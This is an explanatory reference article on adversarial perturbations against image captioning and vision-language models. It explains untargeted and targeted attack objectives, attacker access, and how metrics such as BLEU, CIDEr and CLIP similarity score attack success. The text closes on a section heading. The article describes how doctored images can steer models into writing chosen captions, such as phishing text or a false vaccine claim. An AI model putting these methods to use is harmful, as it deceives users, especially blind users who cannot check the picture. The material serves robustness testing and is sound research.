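# Adversarial perturbations against image captioning models: untargeted and targeted attacks, and how robustness is scored

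## Image captioning models, perturbations and the two kinds of attack

An image captioning model writes a sentence describing a picture. Website owners can use one to describe photographs to blind visitors, and search engines can use one to index pictures by content. An adversarial perturbation is a change to the pixels, usually too small for a person to notice, computed to make the model write something else. In *Attacking Visual Language Grounding with Adversarial Examples*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017) published what they believed was the first method for computing such changes against captioning models. In their opening example, the model captioned a photograph "A red stop sign sitting on the side of a road." After the change, the photograph looked the same, but the model captioned it "A brown teddy bear laying on top of a bed."

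### From pixels to a sentence

A colour picture reaches the model as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel. An image encoder turns the grid into feature vectors, which are lists of numbers that record what the picture contains. A decoder then writes the caption from those vectors, one word at a time. At each position it gives every word in its vocabulary a probability, which depends on the picture and on the words so far. The probability of a whole caption is the product of these:

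p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Here x is the picture and y₁ to yₙ are the words. Suppose the decoder gives "a" a probability of 0.9, then "red" 0.4, "stop" 0.8 and "sign" 0.95. The opening "a red stop sign" has a probability of about 0.27, the product of the four. Products of many such factors get very small, so researchers take logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. The loss is the negative of that sum, so it is lower for captions the model is more likely to write. Training lowers the loss on captions written by people, and most attacks on captioning models raise or lower the same loss.

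The caption also depends on how words are chosen using the model's probabilities. *Show and Tell* (Vinyals, Toshev and colleagues, 2014) used beam search, which keeps the best few partial sentences at every step (20 in this case) and extends each of them. Taking only the best word at each step lowered the BLEU score, which measures the word sequences a caption shares with a comparison caption, by about 2 points. With either method, each word depends on the ones before it, so if a perturbation changes "stop" to "teddy" early on, the rest of the sentence tends to fit "teddy".

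The model by Vinyals and colleagues is the standard example of the older form. Its encoder was a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the picture, and they first trained it to classify images. Its decoder was a recurrent network, which carries a running memory from word to word. The decoder received the picture once, as a single vector, before the first word. Feeding the picture in again at every word made results worse, because the network overfitted to noise in the image. *Show, Attend and Tell* (2015) added attention, which lets the decoder weight different parts of the picture as it writes. The follow-up by Vinyals, Toshev and colleagues (2016), also titled *Show and Tell*, came with an open-source implementation, and Chen and colleagues ran their main experiments on a pretrained public version of this model.

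Current captioning models use a different encoder and decoder. The encoder is usually CLIP or a related model, trained on pairs of images and texts so that a picture and its description have similar vectors. Encoders of this type cut the picture into square patches, for instance 16 by 16 pixels, and turn each patch into a vector, as Vo (2026) explains in the textbook *From Pixels to Prompts*. The decoder is a large language model. In *Visual Instruction Tuning*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) joined the two in a model named LLaVA, using one trained matrix to convert CLIP's features into vectors of the same size as the language model's word vectors. The language model then receives the picture as a sequence of extra "words" alongside the user's instruction. The caption's probability is still the product above, now also conditioned on the instruction.

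Other vision-language models connect the image encoder to the language model differently. OpenFlamingo, which Schlarmann and Hein (2023) attacked in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Modal Foundation Models*, has extra attention layers that let the language model use the image features. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes a model with a SigLIP-2 encoder (a CLIP-type model), a small network that merges each two-by-two block of features into one, and a language model. The model also feeds features from three depths of the encoder into the first three layers of the language model.

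The encoder matters most to an attacker because a change to the pixels can affect the caption only through it. In *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) built 210 models from 70 encoders and three language models, and they stress that the encoder determines what visual information the language model receives. Developers also reuse encoders. LLaVA and the OpenFlamingo model that Schlarmann and Hein attacked use different language models and connect them to the encoder differently, but both contain CLIP's ViT-L/14 encoder. Liu and colleagues kept that encoder's weights frozen throughout LLaVA's training.

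### How large a perturbation is

Papers write the altered picture as x + δ, where x is the original picture and δ is the perturbation. They measure the size of δ mainly with two norms. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single colour value, and the ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of all the squared changes. An ℓ∞ budget of ε = 1/255 lets every colour value change by up to 1/255 of its range, the smallest change an 8-bit image file can store. An ℓ2 limit caps the total change instead, so a few pixels may change a lot if the rest hardly change.

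Schlarmann and Hein allowed perturbations of up to 1/255 and 4/255. *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks* (2025) reports results at 8/255 against BLIP-2, another vision-language model. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, tested versions of LLaVA at 4/255 and 8/255. Chen and colleagues reported an average ℓ2 norm of 2.213 for their whole-caption attack, which looks much larger than 1/255 (about 0.004).

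On the same pixel scale, the average perturbation that Chen and colleagues reported was a little over half as long, in ℓ2 terms, as the longest one possible when each colour value can move by at most 1/255. (The figures in this paragraph and the next are this reference's own arithmetic.) The convolutional network in the model they attacked takes colour images of 299 by 299 pixels, which have 299 × 299 × 3 = 268,203 colour values. On a scale from 0 to 1, the largest ℓ2 norm within that limit comes from moving every value by 1/255, which gives √268,203 / 255, or about 2.03. Chen and colleagues used a scale from −1 to 1, which is twice as wide, so their average norm of 2.213 becomes about 1.11 on the scale from 0 to 1. Spread evenly, that would change each colour value by roughly 0.54 of a 1/255 step.

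The 2017 perturbations may not have been spread evenly across the image. An ℓ2 norm of 1.11 is compatible with some pixels moving by dozens of steps, so one cannot conclude that these perturbations would have fitted inside a 1/255 budget. The largest ℓ2 norm possible within that budget also depends on image size, rising from 2.03 to 2.28 at the 336 by 336 pixels that Malik and colleagues used. Schlarmann and Hein set a limit in advance that every image had to respect, whereas Chen and colleagues searched for a small perturbation on each image and averaged the sizes over the successful attacks only. To compare the two attacks, one would have to rerun them with the same norm, scale and image size.

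Schlarmann and Hein call their perturbations hardly visible, especially at a budget of 1/255, and point to example pictures in support. A few examples are weaker evidence than asking a group of viewers to tell altered pictures from originals.

### What the attacker can read

Training a captioning model involves working out, for each weight, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss. An attacker can run the same calculation with the weights held fixed and the pixels free to vary. This gives the gradient with respect to the pixels, which has one number for each colour value, or 268,203 numbers in the example above. The sign of each number shows whether raising that value slightly would raise or lower the loss, and its size shows how strong the effect would be. To make a true caption less likely, the attacker moves every value a small step in the direction that raises the loss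 on that caption. To make a chosen caption more likely, the attacker moves every value in the direction that lowers the loss on the chosen caption. For small changes, the loss moves by about the sum, over all colour values, of gradient times change, so a quarter of a million tiny changes that all move the loss the same way can together change the caption. Because the gradient changes as the picture does, attackers recompute it many times, bringing any value that exceeds the budget back within it.

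All of this requires the model's weights, which the attacker has in a white-box attack. Schlarmann and Hein note that this is the case for any open-source model. In a black-box attack, the attacker has neither weights nor gradients and must either learn from the model's answers or craft the image on another model whose weights are available and hope it also works on the target. Gray-box access is anything in between. For example, an attacker might guess that a closed product contains a public encoder and download that encoder. If the guess is right, the attacker has the first half of the model but still lacks the rest.

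These labels can mean different things in different papers. Malik and colleagues use "black-box" for an attacker who has the model's architecture, weights and gradients, and lacks only knowledge of how the user alters the image before the model processes it, for instance by adding random noise. Most readers would call that gray-box, if not white-box. For a tester, the description of what the attacker knows is therefore more reliable than the label.

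### Two ways to succeed

An untargeted attack succeeds when it makes the caption wrong in any way, while a targeted attack succeeds only when the model produces the caption the attacker chose. For example, OpenFlamingo described a photograph of horses that Schlarmann and Hein attacked as "A herd of horses grazing in a field." After an untargeted attack at 1/255, the caption was "A giraffe in an enclosure is attempting to drink from a bucket." The untargeted attack fully succeeded. If the attacker had instead wanted "Please reset your password", one of the target captions in the same paper, the giraffe caption would have counted as a failure, as would the original caption.

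In the form that Schlarmann and Hein use, and that Malik and colleagues still use in 2026, the two objectives are nearly mirror images:

- Untargeted: within the budget, choose δ to make −log p(y | x + δ) as large as possible, where y is a reference caption, i.e. a human-written description of the picture.
- Targeted: within the budget, choose δ to make −log p(ŷ | x + δ) as small as possible, where ŷ is the target caption.

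The symmetry between the targeted and untargeted objectives is a bit misleading. The targeted objective steers the model towards one sentence, and the attacker can see whether that sentence appears. The untargeted objective only makes the reference caption less likely, which doesn't guarantee that the new caption is wrong. If the reference caption is "Horses eating grass" and the altered picture yields "A herd grazing in a field", the loss may have gone up even though the caption is still true.

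This problem hardly arises in image classification, where researchers first studied adversarial perturbations. A classifier picks from a fixed list of labels, so an untargeted attack succeeds if the label changes, and a targeted attack succeeds if the new label is the one the attacker chose. Chen and colleagues give two reasons why captions cannot be treated like labels. If every distinct sentence counted as a class, there could be more classes than training images. Sentences with the same meaning would also fall into different classes, so a harmless rewording would look like a successful attack.

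People disagree about what counts as a good caption. Vinyals and colleagues paid two workers to rate each generated caption on a four-point scale, from no errors to unrelated to the image, and the workers typically agreed 65% of the time. Whether an attack on a captioning model counts as successful therefore depends on the chosen criterion, such as an exact match with the target or a fall in CIDEr (a score that compares a caption with several reference captions).

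In practice, a captioning model cannot produce every possible sentence. Chen and colleagues point out that a model trained without passive sentences cannot be made to write one, so they took their target captions from sentences the model had already produced for other pictures. This restriction is much looser when the decoder is a large language model. OpenFlamingo, for example, could be made to write "Please reset your password", which does not describe any photograph.

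Chen and colleagues also tested whether fooling the classifier inside a captioning model is enough to steer the caption. They ran two standard classifier attacks on the convolutional network alone, using 800 pictures and assigning each a random wrong label. Both attacks made the network predict the assigned label every time. They then gave the altered pictures to the full captioning model and judged the captions generously, accepting "vegetable" or "food" for the label "broccoli". Only 34.5% of the pictures passed for one attack and 22.4% for the other. This result applies to targeted attacks on a 2017 model, and spoiling a caption requires less than steering it to a chosen meaning. *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks* describes perturbations that disturb a model's embeddings (its internal vectors) and its attention without aiming for a particular sentence,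 and reports a severe drop in the quality of BLIP-2's captions.

### The test pictures and the people at risk

Nearly all of these experiments draw on two collections of photographs, COCO and Flickr30k. COCO, which Microsoft released, had 82,783 training, 40,504 validation and 40,775 test images in the version that Vinyals and colleagues describe. Flickr30k is smaller, with 28,000 images for training and 1,000 each for validation and testing. Human annotators wrote five reference captions for each image. Attacks are slow to compute, so researchers test them on samples. Chen and colleagues used 1,000 COCO images, and Schlarmann and Hein used 1,000 per dataset for their main untargeted tests. Malik and colleagues used 500 per dataset for their main untargeted tests, but only 25 images for their targeted attacks, which ran much longer. Liu and colleagues generated LLaVA's instruction data from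 COCO images, which probably inflates the model's caption scores on unaltered COCO images.

Schlarmann and Hein consider attacks on vision-language models in which a malicious third party alters an image and posts it. An honest user asks a model what the image shows, and the model answers with a false news item or a pointer to a harmful website. The user trusts the answer because the model is usually right and the picture looks normal. The perturbation budget must therefore be small enough that the user doesn't notice the change. Much of the concern about these models has instead been about malicious users, who give a model a doctored image to get output its developer forbids and don't care whether the image looks odd.

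*CaptionFool* (2026) extends the concern to automated systems that rely on captions, such as those used by social media platforms, search engines and self-driving cars. These are scenarios, and the experiments behind them took place in the laboratory, often with full access to the model's weights. Visually impaired people, whom Vinyals and colleagues hoped captioning would help, probably have the least protection, because a blind user can't check the picture and notice that there is no giraffe.

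## Scoring an untargeted attack: how far caption quality falls

Raising the loss on a reference caption does not guarantee a wrong caption, so researchers need to score the captions the model writes under an untargeted attack. They usually caption each picture before and after the attack, compare both captions with the same human-written references, and report how far the average score falls. Most papers use one or more of BLEU, METEOR, ROUGE, CIDEr and SPICE. The first three come from research on machine translation and summarisation, and the other two were made for captions. All five compare only text, without using the picture.

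### What the metrics count

BLEU measures how much of a caption also occurs in the references. For each length n, one takes every sequence of n consecutive words in the caption and finds the share pₙ that a reference also contains. A repeated sequence counts at most as often as it occurs in any single reference, so "a a a a" earns little. BLEU-N combines the lengths from 1 to N:

BLEU-N = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(1/N)

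The brevity penalty, BP, is 1 if the caption's word count c is at least the reference's word count r, and e^(1 − r/c) otherwise. Without it, a model could score well by writing only two words that are likely to appear in the reference.

In the experiments of Chen and colleagues, an attack changed a model's caption from "A red stop sign sitting on the side of a road" to "A brown teddy bear laying on top of a bed". The scores below are this report's own calculations, using the original caption as the reference. The reference has 11 words. The attacked caption has 10, and four of them match ("a" twice, "on" and "of"), so p₁ is 0.4. Only one of its nine word pairs matches ("of a"), so p₂ is 1/9. The brevity penalty is e^(−0.1), or about 0.905. BLEU-1 is then 0.905 × 0.4 ≈ 0.36, and BLEU-2 is 0.905 × √(0.4 × 1/9) ≈ 0.19, although the attacked caption's meaning is wholly wrong.

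No three-word sequence matches, so BLEU-3 and BLEU-4 are 0. On a single picture, however, BLEU-4 may not distinguish a good caption from a false one. The model's second choice for the unaltered picture, "A stop sign on the corner of a street", also shares no three-word sequence with the reference, so its BLEU-4 is 0 too. Researchers avoid most such zeros by adding up the matches over the whole test set before they compute BLEU.

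| Metric | "A stop sign on the corner of a street" | "A brown teddy bear laying on top of a bed" |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU-1 | 0.62 | 0.36 |
| BLEU-2 | 0.43 | 0.19 |
| BLEU-4 | 0 | 0 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.69 | 0.38 |
| METEOR (2005 formula) | 0.59 | 0.29 |

ROUGE-L, the version of ROUGE common in captioning, finds the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both the caption and the reference, with gaps allowed. For the teddy bear caption, this is the four words "a … on … of a". Precision is four divided by the caption's length (4/10), recall is four divided by the reference's length (4/11), and ROUGE-L is a weighted mean of the two.

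METEOR matches single words, accepting shared stems and synonyms as well as exact matches. The original formula combines precision P and recall R as 10PR / (R + 9P), which puts most of the weight on recall. It then reduces the score by up to half if the matched words are scattered in many fragments. Later versions use other weights and give less credit for function words such as "of".

CIDEr deals with such words more thoroughly. It represents each sentence as a list of weights, one for every n-word sequence k:

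weight of k = (share of the sentence's n-word sequences that are k) × log(M / Mₖ)

M is the number of test pictures, and Mₖ is the number whose references contain k. With 1,000 pictures, a word that occurs in the references of 950 has a logarithm of 0.05, while one that occurs in the references of two has a logarithm of 6.2. "Of a" therefore counts for almost nothing and "teddy bear" for a lot. CIDEr then compares the caption c with each of its m references s₁ to sₘ:

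CIDErₙ(c) = (1/m) × [cos(g(c), g(s₁)) + … + cos(g(c), g(sₘ))]

Here g is the list of weights, and cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for lists in the same proportions and 0 for lists with nothing in common. The final score is the mean of CIDErₙ for n from 1 to 4. The standard COCO evaluation code computes a variant, CIDEr-D, which also lowers the score when the caption and reference differ in length and multiplies the result by 10. Papers usually multiply that by another 100, so good models score above 100. Schlarmann and Hein gave 155.1 as the best COCO result in 2023.

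SPICE uses a parser to extract objects, attributes and relations from the caption and the references, such as "sign", "sign is red" and "sign on side". Its score combines precision and recall over these items rather than over word sequences. The teddy bear caption should score 0 because neither the bear nor the bed is in the reference.

### The score of an unrelated caption

A real test set has five references per picture, so more of the small words match than in the example above. A false caption sometimes also names something that happens to be in the picture. Unrelated captions therefore have an average score above zero on all of these metrics over many pictures.

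Wrong captions can still score well above zero. Chen and colleagues had two captioning models describe the same 1,000 unaltered pictures and scored one model's captions against the other's. BLEU-1 was 0.649, ROUGE 0.604 and BLEU-4 0.352, which gives an idea of how mostly correct captions score. They then altered the pictures to make one of the models produce the caption of some other, random picture, and scored its new captions against its old ones. In the setting where the attack worked best, BLEU-1 was still 0.339 and ROUGE 0.328, about half of the earlier values, while BLEU-4 was down to 0.066. Some of the new captions may have stayed correct, so wrong captions alone would probably score a little lower.

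Schlarmann and Hein measured the floor for CIDEr by shuffling 1,000 human captions among their COCO pictures and scoring the result. Over 100 repetitions, the average score was 3.01, with a standard deviation of 0.81. The check takes little compute, and a tester should repeat it for each dataset because CIDEr's weights depend on the references in the test set.

With the floor known, one can express the same fall in several ways. Under an untargeted attack at 1/255, the CIDEr score of OpenFlamingo on COCO fell from 84.01 to 9.59. (The figures in the list are this reference's own arithmetic.)

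- Absolute drop: 84.01 − 9.59 = 74.42 points.
- Share retained: 9.59 / 84.01 = 11.4%.
- Share retained above the floor: (9.59 − 3.01) / (84.01 − 3.01) = 8.1%.

The absolute drop is the least useful for comparisons, because a model with a high score can fall further. OpenFlamingo scored 59.57 on unaltered Flickr30k pictures, so even a fall to zero would look milder than the drop on COCO. The two shares differ little here because CIDEr's floor is low. Correcting for the floor matters much more with BLEU-1 or ROUGE, because an attack could make every caption wrong and still leave about half the score.

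How damaging an attack looks depends on the metric, as the results of two papers that report all five metrics show. *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) attacked COCO images at 8/255, and *MAA* (Zhang, Bai and Huang, 2025) attacked them at 4/255. Both papers made the adversarial images on one model and tested the captions of another. The table gives the scores before and after each paper's own attack. The shares retained, in brackets, were calculated for this report.

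| Metric | Attack at 8/255 | Attack at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU-4 | 39.7 → 18.1 (46%) | 39.28 → 22.82 (58%) |
| METEOR | 31.0 → 18.7 (60%) | 30.66 → 21.88 (71%) |
| ROUGE-L | 60.0 → 42.8 (71%) | 59.63 → 47.85 (80%) |
| CIDEr | 133.3 → 56.3 (42%) | 131.43 → 84.03 (64%) |
| SPICE | 23.8 → 11.9 (50%) | 23.46 → 15.91 (68%) |

The 8/255 attack looks much more damaging when measured by CIDEr than by ROUGE-L, so someone could make the model look fragile or sturdy by choosing which score to quote. Much of the gap probably comes from the metrics' different floors, meaning the scores they give to unrelated captions.

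The metrics can also disagree about which of two attacks is stronger. Zhang and colleagues tested ETU, which applies the same perturbation to every picture, and VLATTACK, which computes a new one for each. When both attacks used the same source model, ETU did slightly more damage by BLEU-4, METEOR and ROUGE. But ETU lowered CIDEr only from 131.43 to 128.57, while VLATTACK lowered it to 114.12. Because the gap is this wide on only one metric, it may be an error in the published numbers. Readers could not have noticed the discrepancy if the paper had reported only one metric.

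### Similarity scores from CLIP

Word-matching metrics work badly on long captions. COCO references have around ten words, while a vision-language model may answer with a paragraph. CIDEr-D multiplies each comparison by e^(−d²/72), where d is the difference in length in words. For a 50-word description and a 10-word reference, that factor is about two in ten billion (this report's own calculation), so an accurate description scores practically zero even without an attack.

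CLIP can score a caption without reference captions, using the cosine between the image's vector and the caption's vector to measure how well the two match. The standard version, CLIPScore, multiplies this cosine by 2.5 and sets negative values to 0. Yu and colleagues used the plain cosine when they attacked five vision-language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, because word-overlap metrics can miss errors of meaning in free-form answers.

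Zhang and colleagues ran MiniGPT-4 and Llama 3.2, two vision-language models with public weights, on clean and attacked pictures. They used CLIP's text encoder to turn the answers into vectors, then measured the similarity between the model's answer for the attacked picture and its answers for the clean one. This method treats the model's clean answers as correct, even when they contain mistakes.

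They also measured a floor by shuffling the answers among the pictures. The shuffled answers had an average similarity of 0.406 in the first test and 0.441 in the second, so a score of 0.4 means "unrelated", not "40% correct". The floor also varied widely between versions of CLIP. For the same texts in the second test, it was 0.302 with one text encoder and 0.631 with another.

The strongest attack left average scores of 0.793 and 0.821, far above the floor, and the weakest left 0.818 and 0.848. Zhang and colleagues call the effect on these large models small. It may be even smaller than it looks, because such models word their answers differently from one query to the next, so two answers about the same clean picture would also score below 1. Zhang and colleagues allowed for this variation by comparing each attacked answer with several clean ones, but the comparison doesn't include a score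 for clean answers against each other.

Scoring captions with CLIP can make an attack look more effective than it was, a problem that word matching doesn't have. Many attacks work by pushing a picture's CLIP vector away from the vector of its description. If the tester then uses CLIP to compare the caption with the altered picture, the similarity falls even if the caption is perfect, because the score depends on the same vector that the attack moved.

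Scoring with a different encoder helps only if the attack doesn't transfer to it. Yu and colleagues used ALBEF, a model that matches pictures with texts, to generate their adversarial pictures, and scored the captions with CLIP. But in their retrieval tests on Flickr30k, which also changed one word of the text, examples made on ALBEF fooled the two CLIP models 70% to 75% of the time. In defining the score, they don't specify whether CLIP received the original or the altered picture. Scoring the adversarial picture's caption against the original picture avoids the problem because the scorer never receives the perturbation.

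Comparing text with text also avoids this problem. Zhang and colleagues made their adversarial images using CLIP's ViT-B/16 version and used the same version's text encoder as one of five scorers. Once its floor is allowed for, that encoder did not give lower scores than the others, as it would have if using the same version had exaggerated the damage. If an unchanged answer scores 1, the portion of the score above the floor that remained after the attack was about 65% in the first test, where the five scorers ranged from 64% to 66%, and 72% in the second, where they ranged from 62% to 72% (this reference's own arithmetic).

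CLIP also has trouble scoring long answers, because its original text encoder accepts at most 77 tokens (words or pieces of words). An error late in a long description may therefore go unscored. Yu and colleagues asked for descriptions within 50 words, most of which should fit. Zhang and colleagues asked for "all the details" in their captioning test, which invites longer descriptions.

Both papers score the attacked captions with automatic metrics rather than human ratings. Evidence that a metric's scores match human ratings on ordinary captions would only partly make up for this. Ordinary captions tend to be roughly right and differ in small errors, while an attack can produce sentences about something else entirely. A metric could rank ordinary captions sensibly and still rank two false captions in an order that means nothing to a reader. For important tests, it is worth having people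 read at least a sample of the attacked captions.

### From a score to a success rate

Many papers report an attack success rate, which is easier to grasp than a fall in CIDEr. For an untargeted attack this requires a threshold τ. The tester scores each picture separately and counts a success wherever the score is below τ:

attack success rate = (pictures with a score below τ) / (pictures attacked)

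The result depends heavily on τ. Suppose the two captions in the first table came from an attack and were scored with BLEU-1. At τ = 0.4, the teddy bear caption (0.36) counts as a success and the stop sign caption (0.62) doesn't, as one would want. At τ = 0.3 neither counts, and at τ = 0.7 both do. With BLEU-4, the stop sign caption would count as a success at any threshold above zero.

Yu and colleagues report success rates under two rules. Under the first, an attack succeeds if the CLIP similarity falls below the mean similarity on the original inputs. The second averages the success rate over fixed thresholds from 0.20 to 0.40, in steps of 0.005. These are the results for their own attack:

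| Model | Mean similarity after the attack | Success rate, threshold at the clean mean | Success rate, averaged over fixed thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 0.2973 | 10.5% | 51.3% |
| Qwen2-VL | 0.3017 | 30.8% | 49.1% |
| Claude 3.5 | 0.2981 | 67.7% | 51.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.3264 | 62.4% | 37.1% |
| GPT-4o | 0.3299 | 67.5% | 35.5% |

Both columns are based on the same captions, but the two rules rank the models differently. BLIP-2 is the most robust of the five models by the first rule and the least robust by the second, while GPT-4o goes from nearly the worst to the best.

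The averaged rate adds little information beyond the mean similarity. A caption with similarity s between 0.20 and 0.40 counts as a success at about (0.40 − s) / 0.20 of the thresholds. By this reference's own arithmetic, substituting the mean similarities gives 51.4% for BLIP-2 and 35.1% for GPT-4o, almost exactly the reported rates. The calculation doesn't use the clean score, so a model whose captions had a mean similarity of 0.30 on untouched pictures would show a "success rate" of about 50% with no attack.

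Using the clean mean as the threshold has a similar weakness. If there is one mean per model, roughly half of the unaltered captions already fall below it, so an attack that did nothing would score around 50%. That makes GPT-4o's 67.5% less striking. BLIP-2's 10.5% is hard to explain under this assumption, because an attack that lowers similarity should push the rate above half. Sample selection may also affect the rates, since Yu and colleagues compute them only on samples that the clean model handled correctly, and "correctly" needs a separate definition for captions.

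Both weaknesses are easy to expose. The tester can apply the success rule to the unaltered pictures, and to pictures with random noise of the same size, and print those rates next to the attack's. (Attack ensembles also use score thresholds, but to save computation on pictures whose captions have already collapsed.)

Comparing two attacks doesn't require a threshold. Yu and colleagues also counted how many images each attack left with the lower similarity. Against BLIP-2, their attack did so on 603 images and the older SA-AET on 252, excluding ties. Such a count shows which attack is stronger by the chosen score, but not whether either made the captions false.

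### When the attacked caption is not a sentence

In *Exact Adversarial Attack to Image Captioning via Structured Output Learning* (2019), Xu, Wu and colleagues rejected counting as a way to score attacks. Their paper is mainly about targeted attacks, but they also ran a short untargeted test on the *Show, Attend and Tell* model. The attack lowered the probability of the model's original caption for the clean picture, while a penalty kept the perturbation small. They show two of the resulting captions, and neither is grammatical.

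Their explanation is that a classifier pushed away from one label lands on another, whereas a captioning model pushed away from the right caption tends to produce a meaningless string of words, because many such strings surround any meaningful caption. They concluded that it "makes no sense to calculate how many captions are fooled by untargeted attacks". They also inferred that the captioning models of the time had not learned grammar very well.

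Two captions from one model are weak evidence for such a general claim, and OpenFlamingo behaved differently. Schlarmann and Hein show eight pictures that they did not pick for effect, with the captions after untargeted attacks. At 1/255, a picture of Japanese food became "Serena Williams and her husband, Alexis Ohanian, at the inauguration." A plane taking off became "Abe Vigoda watching the Super Bowl", and a public toilet covered in graffiti became "Two men cleaning an underwater oil spill." Some are odd ("A pug in an onion"), but they read like captions of some other picture, so it makes sense to count them.

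The most likely reason for the difference is the decoder. OpenFlamingo generates captions with a seven-billion-parameter language model trained on far more text than captions alone, so each word tends to fit the previous ones even when the image features are wrong. But the two experiments also differ in perturbation size and attack details, and neither paper isolates the cause.

At 4/255 the objection becomes somewhat stronger again. A few of the captions are still fluent, such as "Pitbull getting a flu shot" for the herd of horses. Others start to repeat words, such as "Armadillo is riding armadillo" and "Possum yawning and possum yawning again". For a group of giraffes, the model wrote "spider web" over and over.

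By CIDEr, the attack at 4/255 is stronger than the one at 1/255. OpenFlamingo scored 1.69 on COCO at 4/255, compared with 9.59 at 1/255. Even shuffled human captions scored higher, averaging 3.01, because they still describe everyday scenes and share common phrases with the references, whereas "spider web spider web" shares almost nothing with them.

A lower score doesn't necessarily mean more harm. A blind user who hears "spider web" eight times will realise that something has gone wrong. At 1/255 the model captioned the same giraffes "A girl surfing in the sand", and the user couldn't tell from that sentence that it was false. A tester who cares about deception should therefore count fluent false captions separately from broken text. People can sort a few hundred captions by hand. For larger sets, the probability that a language model assigns to a caption without receiving the picture is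 a rough measure of fluency.

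## Scoring a targeted attack: when the output counts as the attacker's

In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses a caption and tries to make the model write it. Models often write something close to the target without matching it exactly, and researchers disagree about how close the output must be. Whether an output counts as a success can therefore depend on the criterion used.

Suppose a model captions a photograph "A man on a skateboard in the air", and an attacker wants it to write "A man riding a wave on top of a surfboard". After the attack, the model writes "A man on a surfboard in the air". The table scores both captions against the target, under the criteria that one can work out by hand. (The example is invented, and the scores for all the surfing captions in this section are this reference's own arithmetic.)

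| Criterion | After the attack | Before the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match with the target | no | no |
| Caption contains the target | no | no |
| Right words at right positions, precision | 3/8 | 3/8 |
| Right words at right positions, recall | 3/10 | 3/10 |
| Keywords present (man, wave, surfboard) | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| BLEU-1 | 0.49 | 0.39 |
| BLEU-2 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| BLEU-4 | 0 | 0 |

### Matching the target's words

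Exact match is the strictest criterion. It accepts only the target caption, so it rejects many others that any reader would accept, such as "A man rides a wave on top of a surfboard". It also works poorly for vision-language models, which often begin with something like "The image shows". A tester who uses it should at least ignore capitalization and punctuation.

Schlarmann and Hein counted an attack as successful if the output contained the exact target caption, even with other words around it. OpenFlamingo sometimes finished its caption, wrote "Output:" and continued with more text, so they cut everything from that word onwards. Otherwise, a target that appeared in the extra text would have counted as a success. Checking for the exact caption still rejects every rewording of it, and can accept an output that quotes the target only to deny it.

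Xu and colleagues needed a different criterion because their attacker may fix some words of the caption and leave the others free. They check whether each fixed word appears at its exact position:

precision = (fixed positions with the right word) / (fixed positions that the caption reaches)

recall = (fixed positions with the right word) / (all fixed positions)

An attack's "success sign" is 1 if the output caption has the attacker's chosen word at every fixed position and 0 otherwise. The success rate is the average success sign over all attacks. When the target is a whole caption, every position is fixed. Precision is the number of correct words at fixed positions divided by the number of fixed positions the caption reaches, and recall divides the same number by all the fixed positions. The surfboard caption matches its target at positions 1, 2 and 4 ("a", "man" and "a"). It has eight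 words and the target has ten, so precision is 3/8 and recall is 3/10. If the attacker had fixed only "man" at position 2 and "surfboard" at position 10, precision would be 1/1, because the caption ends before position 10, and recall would be 1/2.

Precision and recall show how close the failed attacks came. In one test on the *Show and Tell* model, Xu and colleagues produced the whole target caption 44% of the time, with an average recall of 66%. Successful attacks have a recall of 100%, so the failed ones must have averaged about 40% (this reference's own arithmetic).

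A weakness of counting by position is that one extra word at the start shifts every word after it. "There is a man riding a wave on top of a surfboard" contains the whole target, but no word is in the right place, so precision and recall are both 0. "A man riding a horse on top of a hill" has eight of the ten words in the right place and scores 0.8 on both.

Chen and colleagues also had a version of their attack in which the caption only needed to include certain keywords, anywhere in the sentence. If the keywords are "man", "surfboard" and "wave", the caption "A man carries a surfboard away from a wave" counts as a success despite its different meaning, while "A surfer catches a big wave" counts as a failure even though it describes the scene the attacker wanted. The result also depends on which keywords are chosen, since the attack in the example succeeds with "man" and "surfboard" but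 fails when "wave" is added.

### BLEU and CIDEr against the target

BLEU can also measure how close the output came to the target caption, which replaces the human reference. In the example, five of the output's eight words match ("a" twice, "man", "on" and "surfboard"), so p₁ is 0.625. The brevity penalty is e^(1 − 10/8), or about 0.78, which gives a BLEU-1 of 0.49.

BLEU counts matches in a sentence's generic phrasing as much as matches in its content. "A man riding a horse on top of a hill" has a BLEU-4 of 0.53 against the surfing target, although it mentions neither a wave nor a surfboard, while "A surfer catches a big wave" scores 0. A tester who set a BLEU-4 threshold between those scores would accept the horse caption and reject the surfer caption.

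Schlarmann and Hein reported BLEU-4 alongside their containment rate, after cutting each output to the number of words in the target. The cut stops surplus text from lowering the score, although it would also chop the end off a target that came after a few introductory words. At a budget of 1/255, with no example images in the prompt, the two measures compared as follows:

| Target caption | Outputs containing the target | BLEU-4 (out of 100) |
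|---|---|---|
| "Please reset your password" | 51.66% | 51.51 |
| "A person suffers severe side effects after vaccination" | 4.00% | 10.04 |

BLEU-4 adds almost nothing to the success rate for the first target. That target has only four words, so it contains a single four-word sequence, and an individual output cut to four words gets either the maximum score or zero. The second target has eight words, so an output can get part of the sentence right, and BLEU-4 measures some progress that the success rate misses.

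Schlarmann and Hein rejected CIDEr for scoring targeted attacks because its weighting reduces the importance of the target string. CIDEr gives a weight of 0 to any word sequence that occurs in every picture's references. They used the same target for every picture in a test, so if that target were the only reference, all of its words would have a weight of 0, and an attack that forced the target on every picture would get the lowest possible score.

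If the weights came from COCO's human captions instead, a word like "vaccination", which is rare in descriptions of everyday photographs, would count for far more than "person" or "suffers". An output could then get most of the single-word credit by mentioning a vaccination in any context. CIDEr is a better fit when each picture has its own target, but it still measures agreement on rare words, and the attacker may care about the common ones.

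### Similarity of meaning, and the clean image as a control

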